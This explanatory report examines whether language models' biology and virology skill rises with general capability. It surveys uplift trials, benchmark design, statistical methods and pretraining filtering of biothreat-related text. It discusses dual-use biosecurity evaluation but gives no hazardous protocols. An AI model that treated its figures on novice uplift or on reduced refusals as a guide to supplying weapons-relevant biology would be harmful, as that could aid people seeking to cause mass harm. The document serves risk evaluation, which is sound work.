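# Does biology and virology skill in general language models rise with overall capability?

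## The question and the measures it needs

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and can then write, calculate and answer questions. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, are general-purpose, yet they have become good at biology, including virology, the study of viruses. Much of that knowledge is dual-use. Understanding how a virus replicates can help a person make a vaccine. It can also help someone with bad intent attempt a weapon, though that person would need much more than this knowledge. Developers, governments and independent testers therefore measure what each new model can do in biology and how much it helps the people who use it.

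Language models' scores on biology tests have risen quickly. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, publishes a dashboard with more than three years of results for models from nine companies, and the leading models have outscored human experts on it. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about that work, Cai presented the rise as part of AI's rapid general progress, which "also extends to biology". It is harder to establish whether biology skill simply follows general progress and whether that progress helps the people who use the models.

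The debate is young. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, trace it to a classroom exercise, and the main events since then fit on a few lines:

- 2023: In a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chatbots name candidate pandemic pathogens, and researchers begin to ask how much such answers add to a web search.
- Early 2024: OpenAI and the research institute RAND report trials in which people plan with a model or with the internet alone. Neither finds a significant difference.
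- Spring 2025: SecureBio and its partners publish the Virology Capabilities Test, a practical exam on which the best model outscores virologists.
- February 2026: Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report large gains for beginners working at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports no significant gain in overall success for beginners in a physical laboratory.
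- November 2026: Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, go back through the transcripts of the laboratory trial and find that the models often gave wrong advice.
- December 2026: SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in the biology results of OpenAI's newest flagship, with no distinct step up.

### Three claims that can come apart

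Language models that score well on tests in one subject, such as mathematics, also tend to score well in unrelated subjects, such as programming and law. General capability is what those scores have in common, summarised as one number. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by combining each model's results on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. SecureBio uses the same method to calculate a Bio Capabilities Index from biology benchmarks, so the two indices can be compared.

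"Does biology skill rise with general capability?" sounds like one question. It contains three claims:

- Across models: those with higher general capability score higher in biology.
- Over time: biology scores rise steadily as general capability does.
- In people: those who work with more capable models achieve more.

Either the claim across models or the claim over time can be true without the other. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both grow with age, but within a single class of ten-year-olds they are almost unrelated. Models could behave the same way. A chart that pools every model from 2023 to 2026 will show biology and general capability rising together even if the two scores are barely related among models from the same month. The opposite can also happen. If biology scores stayed flat for a year and then jumped for every developer at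 once, the order of the models would look the same before and after, but the rise over time would not be steady.

Models' biology and virology scores can rise with overall capability while the people using the models may gain nothing. A person has to ask a useful question, notice when the answer is wrong, and then carry out the work. Testing whether people benefit more as models improve also requires comparing models of different capability, because a trial with one generation shows only how much those models helped.

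If biology skill rises with general capability, developers can use a rise in general scores as an early warning to run the more expensive biology tests and put safeguards in place. General scores are quick to obtain and available for almost every model, whereas trials with people are slow. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that safety researchers might manage one proper laboratory trial a year, far too few to cover each release. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues for preparing in advance, using hacking as its example. Security experts had watched models pass milestones for years, yet American officials still had no procedure ready for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It is harder to decide when a model becomes dangerous in biology, because causing harm requires physical work as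 well as information.

An alarm based on general capability would miss a model that was mediocre in general but excellent in biology. It would go off too late if biology skill rose in sudden jumps. If better models did not make people more capable, it would give false warnings, which are less serious than missed or late ones but wear out the people who have to respond.

### Uplift and the words around it

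Uplift means how much better people do with a model than with the internet alone. If twenty people each try to assemble a wardrobe with a web browser, and twenty others try with a browser and a chatbot, uplift is the difference in how many succeed. The comparison group has internet access because a chatbot that repeats a public web page adds little. Zhang and colleagues use the word in this sense, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects definitions that contradict one another. RAND researchers count any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI safety institute ties the word to bad actors and real-world harm, and OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model, with no people involved. Chan and colleagues define it as an AI system's own ability to do research tasks faster and with less human expertise. A report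 of "uplift" can therefore refer to the performance of people using a model or of the model itself.

A study has a null result when it finds no statistically significant difference, which means that chance could easily have produced whatever gap appeared. A real difference may still exist, because a study with few participants can miss it. If 2 out of 10 people succeed with the internet and 4 out of 10 with a model, the success rate has doubled, but chance remains a good explanation. If the results are 20 out of 100 and 40 out of 100, chance would rarely produce such a gap. SecureBio warns that people may read a null result as "no risk" when it should be read as a sign that the trial's design can't detect the risk.

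An expert baseline is the score that qualified people get on the same questions as the model, under stated conditions. A model's score means little without this comparison. The conditions matter as much as the baseline score, and include whether the experts could search the web, how long they had, and whether the questions fell within their own speciality.

In these trials, novices are participants with little or no experience of laboratory biology, though they may be well educated and skilled at using a chatbot. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology could gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies, so a result for novices does not apply to everyone.

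Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down, such as how a bolt feels when it is tight enough. Sceptics of AI-assisted weapons rely heavily on it in their arguments. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, distinguish its "somatic" part, the physical skill of handling an experiment, which written tests generally miss. Written questions can test other tacit knowledge, such as which step to suspect when an experiment fails. Ho and Berg also think that the sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of the somatic part, because expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above the other obstacles. Rodriguez and colleagues grant that a good recipe book does not make a great chef, but add that a novice who keeps getting feedback from a model might become good enough.

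### From written questions to the laboratory bench

SecureBio sorts the evidence on AI and biological risk into tiers. The lowest tier is arguments from first principles, which got the field started. In late 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found the research still "nascent and often speculative". The highest tier is real incidents, but nobody wants to wait for them, and investigators would struggle to prove that the AI had made the difference. Five kinds of study fall between these tiers, ranging from written questions, which have the weakest link with the real world, to wet-lab trials, which have the strongest.

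Written questions are the cheapest measure. SecureBio calls them static evaluations. The model either picks all the correct options from a list or writes an answer that a grader marks against a rubric. The same questions can be given to every new model, so written tests supply most of the evidence for claims across models and over time. A poor score is reassuring, provided the testers tried hard to get the model's best work, but Ho and Berg call a good score "highly ambiguous". In one widely used set, for example, models have to spot errors that the set's makers planted in public protocols. Nobody knows how closely these errors resemble real ones, and a wrongdoer could look up the correct protocol.

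Scores on written questions can also overstate a model's ability if the answers have leaked into its training data. They can understate it if the testers gave the model poor instructions or no tools, or if the model declines to answer. A model that OpenAI released in October 2026 shows the effect of refusals. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as the company's flagship GPT-6 Astra, but refuses less in biology. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), a news report, gives the company's own figures for a test of biological-risk knowledge. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and got 78.3% right, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and got 63.3% right. OpenAI had added no training data or further tuning, so the 15-point gap reflects a difference in willingness to answer rather than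 in knowledge.

In an agentic task, the model must complete a job in many steps, using tools such as code and web search. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) is a set of such tasks for biology, including writing code to run liquid-handling robots and designing DNA fragments. It scores the finished work rather than knowledge of the facts behind it, as a quiz would. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data, on the reasoning that the tidy charts in scientific papers hide the ambiguity of daily laboratory work. Such tests are closer to real research than quizzes are. But the results depend on the tools as well as the model, and no person takes part, so they test the claim about people only indirectly.

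In planning trials, participants write a plan, some with a model and some with the internet alone. Specialists grade the plans, but nobody carries them out. These trials can show whether a model improves a person's thinking more than a search engine does, but they can't establish that a plan would work. The results also depend on the graders' rubric, which developers do not always publish. Ho and Berg could not tell how Anthropic had scored one such trial because the company kept the rubric private.

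In silico trials, where people do biology work entirely on a computer, use tasks with checkable answers instead of a graded plan. Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of these tasks. Such trials test whether people can extract a model's knowledge, which no benchmark of the model alone can measure. They don't test whether participants can do physical laboratory work.

Only wet-lab trials, in which people handle cells, DNA and reagents in a physical laboratory, test the whole chain from question to result. When researchers randomly assign participants to a group with the model or an internet-only group, they can credit a difference in success to the model rather than to keener or cleverer participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* argues for such trials on the ground that earlier hands-on studies were rare, short or very small. SecureBio estimates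 that a trial with enough participants costs millions of dollars, while developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands. Ho and Berg point out that even a good trial may overstate uplift if the task is too simple or if the organisers supply a laboratory that a wrongdoer would first have to find, and may understate it if the participants have less time and determination than a real attacker. Members of the internet-only group may also secretly use a chatbot, which shrinks the difference between the groups.

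Chan and colleagues advise against comparing uplift figures directly across these kinds of study. For example, one of the two trials of February 2026 found a large gain on computer tasks and the other had a null result in the laboratory, but these findings do not contradict each other because the participants were doing different work. SecureBio proposes linking these kinds of study with an approach from vaccine research, where an easily measured immune marker can stand in for protection against disease. Researchers would read the chat logs of a few good trials to find where the model helped or misled people, then look for benchmark tasks on which models succeed or fail in the same places. They could then use scores on those tasks to estimate uplift for each new model at a fraction of the cost of a trial. This is still a proposal, and SecureBio describes the link between test scores and potential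 harm as "poorly understood".

### Risk ratios and odds ratios

Trials with people usually report their result as a ratio, and two different ratios are in common use. The risk ratio divides the success rate in one group by the success rate in the other. ("Risk" is a leftover from medicine, where the event is usually an illness.) The odds ratio does the same with odds, which are successes divided by failures. On both scales 1 means no difference. The numbers below are invented, with 100 people in each group:

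| Task | Successes, internet only | Successes, with a model | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.04 |
| Middling | 20 | 40 | 2.0 | 2.67 |
| Easy | 45 | 90 | 2.0 | 11.0 |

In the middling task, the success rates are 40% with a model and 20% without one, so the risk ratio is 2. The odds of success are 40/60, or about 0.67, with a model and 20/80, or 0.25, without one, which gives an odds ratio of 2.67. The model doubles the number of successes in every row, yet the odds ratio ranges from about 2 to 11. The two ratios are nearly equal when success is rare, because almost everyone fails and dividing by the number of failures is much like dividing by the whole group. As success becomes more common, the odds ratio rises further above the risk ratio, so reading it as "times more likely to succeed" overstates the effect.

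The risk ratio has its own drawback, which is that the baseline limits how high it can go. If 25% of the internet group succeeds, the ratio cannot exceed 4, because the model group's success rate cannot exceed 100%. Ho and Berg encountered this problem with an Anthropic trial that had an internet baseline of 25% and a danger threshold of five times the baseline, which taken literally would require a score of 125%. Odds ratios have no such limit, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them directly, which is one reason researchers report them so often.

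Zhang and colleagues state in their summary that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without. If the internet group, which had no models, had answered 20% of the questions correctly, the group with models would have scored 83% if 4.16 is a risk ratio, or 51% if it is an odds ratio. "Times more accurate" usually suggests a risk ratio, but the number is hard to interpret without the two groups' success rates.

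## Measuring how closely biology scores follow general capability

Testing whether more capable models also score higher in biology requires a capability score and a biology score for each model, and a measure of how closely the two agree. Ren, Basart and colleagues calculated all three for 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* (2024). Their procedure also works by hand on a small table.

### From a table of scores to one correlation

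The table has one row per model and one column per benchmark. The biology test stays out of it for now. Some benchmarks are harder than others, and some spread the models more widely, so the next step puts every column on the same scale:

z = (score − column average) ÷ column standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average. A model with a z of 0 is average on that benchmark, and a model with a z of 1 is one standard deviation better than average.

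Principal component analysis then combines the columns. Each benchmark gets a weight w, and the model's capability score is the weighted total:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … , where w₁² + w₂² + … = 1

Many sets of weights meet that condition, and the first principal component is the one that spreads the models' totals most, as measured by variance (the standard deviation squared). If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on all of them, the weights are positive and similar, so the total behaves much like an average. The share of the table's variance that this total captures shows how well one number per model can summarize the whole table.

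The biology test comes in at the last step. The researcher ranks the n models by capability, ranks them again by biology score, and writes d for the difference between a model's two ranks. When no models tie, Spearman's rank correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

A ρ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Epoch AI prefers ranks for benchmark data because scores flatten near the top of a test, so the relation between two benchmarks is seldom linear.

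Here are five invented models, released one a year from A to E:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Maths z | Coding z | Capability score | Biology | Capability rank | Biology rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | −1.41 | −1.41 | −2.0 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 0 | −0.71 | −0.5 | 35 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 30 | 40 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 45 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 50 | 30 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 | 60 | 4 | 5 |
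| E | 60 | 50 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.0 | 55 | 5 | 4 |

The maths average is 40, the coding average is 30, and both columns have a standard deviation of 14.14. When there are only two benchmarks and they rise together, their weights are always equal. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so each weight is 0.707. Model D's standardised scores are 0.71 and 0, which give it a capability score of 0.707 × 0.71 + 0.707 × 0 = 0.5. The five capability scores have a variance of 1.7. The two standardised columns have a variance of 1 each, so the first component captures 1.7 out of 2, or 85%, of the total variance. D and E swap places in the biology ranking, so each has a squared rank difference (d²) of 1, and ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.9.

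### Biosecurity questions in 2024

Ren and colleagues suspected that many tests presented as measures of AI safety were measuring general capability. They built their capability score from twelve benchmarks of common sense, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. The first component explained 70.8% of the variance. They then correlated each safety test with this score and with training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 models.

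For biosecurity they used part of a test called WMDP. They report correlations as percentages, so 87.5% is a ρ of 0.875, and they print the WMDP figures as negative because they count a high score on hazardous knowledge as unsafe. With the sign turned round, the results look like this:

| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biosecurity | 87.5% | 91.1% |
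| WMDP, chemical security | 81.1% | 83.0% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 86.0% | 85.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long passages) | 88.8% | 91.6% |

The biosecurity result of 87.5% is higher than the 77.7% for GPQA, which was also outside the twelve benchmarks and was compared with the same combined score. GPQA is a fairer comparison than the 67.5% that Ren and colleagues give as the average correlation between one capability benchmark and another. A combined score averages out the quirks of its component benchmarks, so a test will usually correlate better with it than with any single benchmark.

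Even that ten-point gap may be due to chance in which models were sampled. With 26 models, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.94 for the biosecurity figure and 0.55 to 0.90 for the GPQA figure, and the two overlap a good deal. The safest reading is that in 2024, scores on the biosecurity questions were about as closely tied to general capability as scores on a reading test.

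### What WMDP can measure

The biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test has 1,273 multiple-choice questions, according to *RippleBench* (2025), which builds on them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used the test in *Deep Ignorance* to check models trained on filtered text. They describe it as a public set of four-option questions, written by subject experts, about knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. The test is called a proxy for that reason, and a high score shows only that a model has absorbed the surrounding science.

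The multiple-choice format is also a problem. Guessing alone earns 25%, and on some questions a test-taker can pick the right option without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions, which left 868, so about a third of the test could be answered using a skill unrelated to biology. Most of Ren and colleagues' twelve benchmarks are multiple-choice as well. A model that is good at spotting the most plausible option would score higher on both the biology test and those benchmarks, which may account for some of the 87.5% correlation.

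The test is also easy now. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined such benchmarks task by task in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report. They found that many tasks are no longer informative and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. If the 2024 calculation is repeated today and every leading model scores close to the maximum, their order will depend mostly on noise, and the correlation with general capability will fall even though biology skill has not diverged from it.

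### How Epoch AI builds its index

Principal component analysis needs a score for every model on every test, but the models of 2026 have not all taken the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index handles this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach. Suppose one model has taken tests 1 and 2, and another has taken tests 2 and 3. Their results on test 2 show how the models compare, which in turn shows how hard test 3 is relative to test 1. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index links 41 benchmarks in this way.

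The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* has three unknowns: a model's capability C, a benchmark's difficulty D, and a slope α for how sharply that benchmark separates models.

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 150 on the index should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. To go from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

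Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from the scores alone, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index uses the best result when a model has several on one benchmark. The calculation does not use release date or training compute, so any rise in the index with either of them is not built into the formula.

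The general score seems reliable. *Frontier Lag* found a rank correlation of 0.918 between the index and Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, across 53 models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) built a separate capability scale and got 0.930 across 504 models. However, Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value while being very capable in its own field, a caveat that matters particularly for biology.

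### The Bio Capabilities Index

SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index, launched in June 2026, applies Epoch AI's formula to biology benchmarks. It should be a better biology score than WMDP because it combines several tests of different difficulty, so it can still distinguish between models when they score near the maximum on the easy tests. SecureBio also runs each test with the same settings for every model. The launch announcement does not list the index's components. They are most likely SecureBio's own tests, which *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes. Those tests include the Virology Capabilities Test, exams in molecular biology and human pathology, and the agent tasks of ABC-Bench.

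Nobody appears to have published a comparison of this index with the ECI, either as a chart or as a correlation.

Epoch AI publishes separate capability indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, but not for biology. It sets each index to 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5, so each rises exactly 20 points between those two models, regardless of how much performance in the field improved. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* therefore warns against using these indices to compare long-term progress between fields. If SecureBio anchored its index to the same two models, biology scores would follow general scores closely by construction. The order of the models would still be informative, as would a sudden jump or a model whose biology score was well above its general score.

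### Correlations among newer models

The closest thing to an update of the 2024 result is an Epoch AI analysis of benchmarks in general, which included models up to Claude Opus 4.5 from late 2025. It compared every pair of benchmarks that had at least five models in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for pairs from different categories. Correlations with the ECI itself had a median of 0.90 but ranged from 0.46 to 0.96. An individual benchmark can therefore follow general capability quite loosely, and a given biology test will not necessarily be near the top of that range.

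The evidence for biology is fragmentary. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) plots the capability of models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini against their error rates on two tests of laboratory protocols. The more capable models tend to make fewer errors. However, part of the capability score comes from LAB-Bench, which is itself a set of biology research tasks. Cai said in December 2025 that trends in other fields "seem to be lining up with bio", but did not quantify this.

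A new calculation would also have to account for refusals, which can badly distort a rank correlation. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refuse between 35% and 90% of the questions on its pathology and molecular biology tests, yet do very well on those they answer. If model E in the invented table refused half the biology questions and the testers marked each refusal as wrong, its score would fall from 55 to 27.5, below that of model A, and ρ would drop from 0.9 to 0. The calculation should therefore use refusal-corrected scores, which count accuracy only over the questions a model agreed to answer, though these can overstate the ability of a model that refuses the hardest ones.

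### What the calendar alone would produce

A correlation of 0.9 between the two indices could arise simply because both grow with time, as shoe size and vocabulary do in schoolchildren. The correlation alone would therefore not show that biology skill follows general capability.

*The Price of Intelligence* reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. If biology scores follow release date just as closely and have no other connection with general capability, the expected correlation between biology scores and general capability is 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.77. (The multiplication is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rank correlations.) A correlation of 0.77 would therefore not be evidence of a link beyond their shared trend over time.

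To see how much is left once the date has done its work, statisticians use a partial correlation. With c for capability, b for biology and t for time:

partial correlation = (r_cb − r_ct × r_bt) ÷ √((1 − r_ct²) × (1 − r_bt²))

On the same assumption, an observed correlation of 0.80 would leave 0.11, and one of 0.90 would leave 0.56. Small differences between high correlations therefore change the result a lot, but samples of a few dozen models are too small to measure those differences reliably.

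The same adjustment is possible on the scores themselves. Draw a straight line through each series over time, and keep only the distance of each model from the line, which is called the residual. For the five invented models:

| Model | Capability | Trend | Residual | Biology | Trend | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | −1.8 | −0.2 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.9 | +0.4 | 35 | 37.5 | −2.5 |
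| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 60 | 52.5 | +7.5 |
| E | 2.0 | 1.8 | +0.2 | 55 | 60 | −5 |

The ordinary correlation, which uses the values themselves instead of ranks, is 0.84 before the adjustment and −0.85 after it. Models with higher general capability than expected for their time had lower biology scores than expected. The numbers in this example were chosen to produce that pattern, but it could not have been detected from the original ρ of 0.9 alone.

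Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, applied this adjustment to real scores on twelve benchmarks, taken from a public leaderboard in July 2026. Zhu used factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but considers only the variance that benchmarks share. The leading factor accounted for 74.5% of that shared variance, and release date explained half of the differences between models on it. After Zhu removed the effect of release date from every benchmark, the leading factor's share fell by 14.9 points, to about 60%. So a large part of what looks like general capability reflects the passage of time, but models released together still differ in a consistent way across tests. None of the twelve benchmarks is devoted to biology, so the study can't show whether these models' biology scores differ in the same way.

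Another check is whether the two scores rise and fall together from year to year. In the invented table, capability rises by 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 from one model to the next, while biology changes by +5, +10, +15 and −5. The two largest increases in capability coincide with biology's smallest gain and its only loss. This check is noisy because each change combines the measurement errors of the earlier and later scores, and when progress between releases is small, the errors can easily be larger than the progress.

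If biology and general scores correlate only because both have risen over time, a developer who just wants an early warning can still use general scores to detect a rise in biology skill while both keep rising. But that kind of correlation gives no reason to expect them to keep rising together.

### Small models, large models and compute

A wide range of model sizes inflates a correlation in much the same way. The models Ren and colleagues tested ranged from Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model) and a capability score of −7.56, to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger and scored 4.85. Almost any test of knowledge will put those two in the same order. Models of similar strength are harder to rank, and these are the comparisons that matter when a company decides how to release its next flagship. In the invented table, keeping only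 the three most capable models cuts ρ from 0.9 to 0.5, though no score has changed.

Epoch AI makes the same point about its own figures. One of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5, a range so wide that the models will rank in much the same order on nearly any benchmark. Another covers only models released since December 2024, whose rankings can differ more from one benchmark to another.

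One remedy is to compare models of similar size or release date. Another is to adjust for size statistically, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) did for openly published models. Zhu reports that the average correlation between tests then fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so part of the original correlation came from differences in model size.

Ren and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of this partial-correlation calculation for biosecurity, with training compute in place of time. Biosecurity scores correlated at 0.875 with capability and 0.911 with compute. For the correlation between capability and compute, Ren and colleagues give 0.965 among base models (models before chat training) and describe the chat models' result as similarly strong. Using 0.965, the partial correlation between biosecurity scores and capability is about −0.04, which is effectively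 zero. Using 0.93 instead, it would be 0.18. These inputs come from slightly different sets of models, so the exact values are unreliable. Still, general capability and biosecurity knowledge may have been hardly related once compute is accounted for.

The relation may still be real. Compute is one of the main ways developers increase general capability, so controlling for it also removes most of the real differences between models. The remaining differences are so small that any test would have difficulty detecting a relation. The 2024 data fit two explanations equally well. Biology knowledge may come with general capability, or larger training runs may produce each separately.

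### Biology inside the general score

The comparison can also be circular. If the general score includes biology questions, it will agree with a biology test partly because both measure biology skill. Ren and colleagues' twelve benchmarks include MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and MMLU, a broad exam that covers biology among dozens of other subjects. The ECI includes GPQA Diamond, a selection of GPQA's questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the ECI's data in which GPQA Diamond had the largest weight, 0.30.

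Circularity can slightly raise a correlation that is already high, but it can't produce a high correlation by itself in a broad index. The squared weights add up to 1, so GPQA Diamond makes up 9% of the component, and biology is only part of GPQA Diamond. The amount a test's correlation can gain from being included in the average is also limited. If k tests were uncorrelated, each would still correlate with their average at 1 ÷ √k, which is 0.16 for the index's 41 benchmarks and 0.29 for Ren and colleagues' twelve.

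It is also the easiest problem to fix, because a researcher can drop every benchmark that includes biology, recalculate the general score, and see whether the correlation holds. Zhu used a stricter test, predicting each benchmark's scores from the other eleven so that it never contributed to the general score. Under the best-fitting statistical models, three factors predicted the held-out scores modestly better than one did. The gain held across the benchmarks, which suggests that a single score leaves out part of what a model can do.

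For biology, what it leaves out may matter more than the correlation itself, because a high average agreement is compatible with a few of the biology specialists that an alarm based on general capability would miss. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) shows how to look for them, using a coding test and GPQA Diamond. The method fits a line that predicts one score from the other and records how far each model falls from it:

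residual = actual score − (slope × other score + constant)

For the invented table, the line predicts a biology score of about 49 for model D, the second most capable of the five. D scored 60, about 11 points higher, even though the rank correlation across the models is 0.9.

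## Why the two rise together, and what can separate them

The 2024 correlations don't show whether general capability leads to biology knowledge or larger training runs produce both. More correlations probably won't settle this, but researchers can change a model's training data and measure which scores change. Since 2025 they have done this by removing biology text before training and by adding biology training afterwards.

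### Four shared causes

The simplest cause is shared training text. Developers train general models on huge collections of web pages, code and papers, and a bigger collection usually contains more virology along with more of everything else, so a model can get better at biology without its developers aiming for that. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) write that large-scale training gives models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately". Their example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from occasional phrases in its English training documents. Shared text should matter most for recall questions, such as those in WMDP, where the answer is usually in a published paper.

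General reasoning should matter more for troubleshooting, where a test-taker must work back from a failed experiment to the most likely mistake. Finding a bug in a program probably takes much the same skill. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) allows a rough check because it gives scores for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computation when answering. It also covers GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with extra biology training.

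| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished lab protocols) | 44.1% | 49.6% | 53.3% |
| ProtocolQA (published lab protocols) | 37.3% | 36.7% | 36.4% |
| Biorisk knowledge | 78.3% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 53.7% | 55.3% | 51.2% |
| DNA sequence design | 13.8% | 16.5% | 13.6% |
| Protein-binding prediction | 0.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |

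For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote three questions on each of 52 protocols they had used themselves, so a model can't just look up the answers. The extra computation raised the score by 5.5 points, which is eight or nine of the 156 questions. On the virology test it added 1.6 points. On ProtocolQA, the two models differed by less than one question out of 108. Longer reasoning seems to help a little, mostly with unfamiliar problems. These figures don't measure how much a model that reasons better would gain, and differences in reasoning between model generations may matter more.

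Some laboratory results are images, such as a stained gel or a microscope slide. The virology questions in the table, which SecureBio supplied, include images. A model that gets better at reading photographs and charts in general should score higher on these questions without learning any virology. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the same model with and without the images, and OpenAI gave them to all three models in the table.

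Coding and search skills come largely from general development, and they should help most with analysing data, handling DNA sequences and looking up recent findings. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes the June 2026 model as combining GPT-5.5's coding and tool use with further life-science training. OpenAI staff told R&D World that the two plugins the company built for life scientists work with any OpenAI model. But tools were not enough in the protein-binding test, where the models had a computer, a browser and predicted 3D structures, and had to find the one working design among five. Even with four attempts, none succeeded on more than about 3% of the problems.

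### The strong and weak claims of inseparability

The many shared causes give some reason to think that nobody can separate hazardous biology from general science, but that claim has a strong and a weak form.

The strong form of this view is that any model good at science must also be good at hazardous biology, whatever its training text contained. On this view, the dangerous facts follow from ordinary ones, so a model that understands genetics and cell biology could work out what it would have learned from papers left out of its training. A reader's question on the forum LessWrong, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, raises this possibility about one of the methods described below. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* also says that some dual-use capabilities might be too entangled with general knowledge for any method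 to separate them cleanly.

The weak form of the claim is that ordinary training teaches models hazardous biology by default, because developers use nearly all the text they can get. A developer who made the effort could leave the hazardous material out.

The strong and weak claims predict different results for a model trained on the same amount of text with the biology removed. If the strong claim is right, the model's biology score should stay close to what its general score predicts. If only the weak claim is right, its biology score should fall while its general score stays about the same.

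### Removing biology text before training

O'Brien and colleagues ran this experiment for *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model got unfiltered text. The strong filter dropped every document containing two or more terms from a list associated with biological threats. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase, which uses more specialist material. In the final phase, a weaker filter sent the flagged documents to a second program, which kept the harmless ones, so only 4.96% were removed.

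| Model | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Both biology columns use WMDP questions. The first leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. For the second, the testers present each option separately and check which one the model assigns the highest probability.

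Guessing earns about 25% on all three tests, so only the part of each score above 25% matters. The strong filter removed 42% of that part on the biology test with visible options, all of it on the biology test with hidden options, and about 9% on MMLU. The weaker filter removed 50%, 84% and less than 1%, respectively. Four of MMLU's 57 subjects overlap with biology, so some of the loss on MMLU may also reflect lost biology skill.

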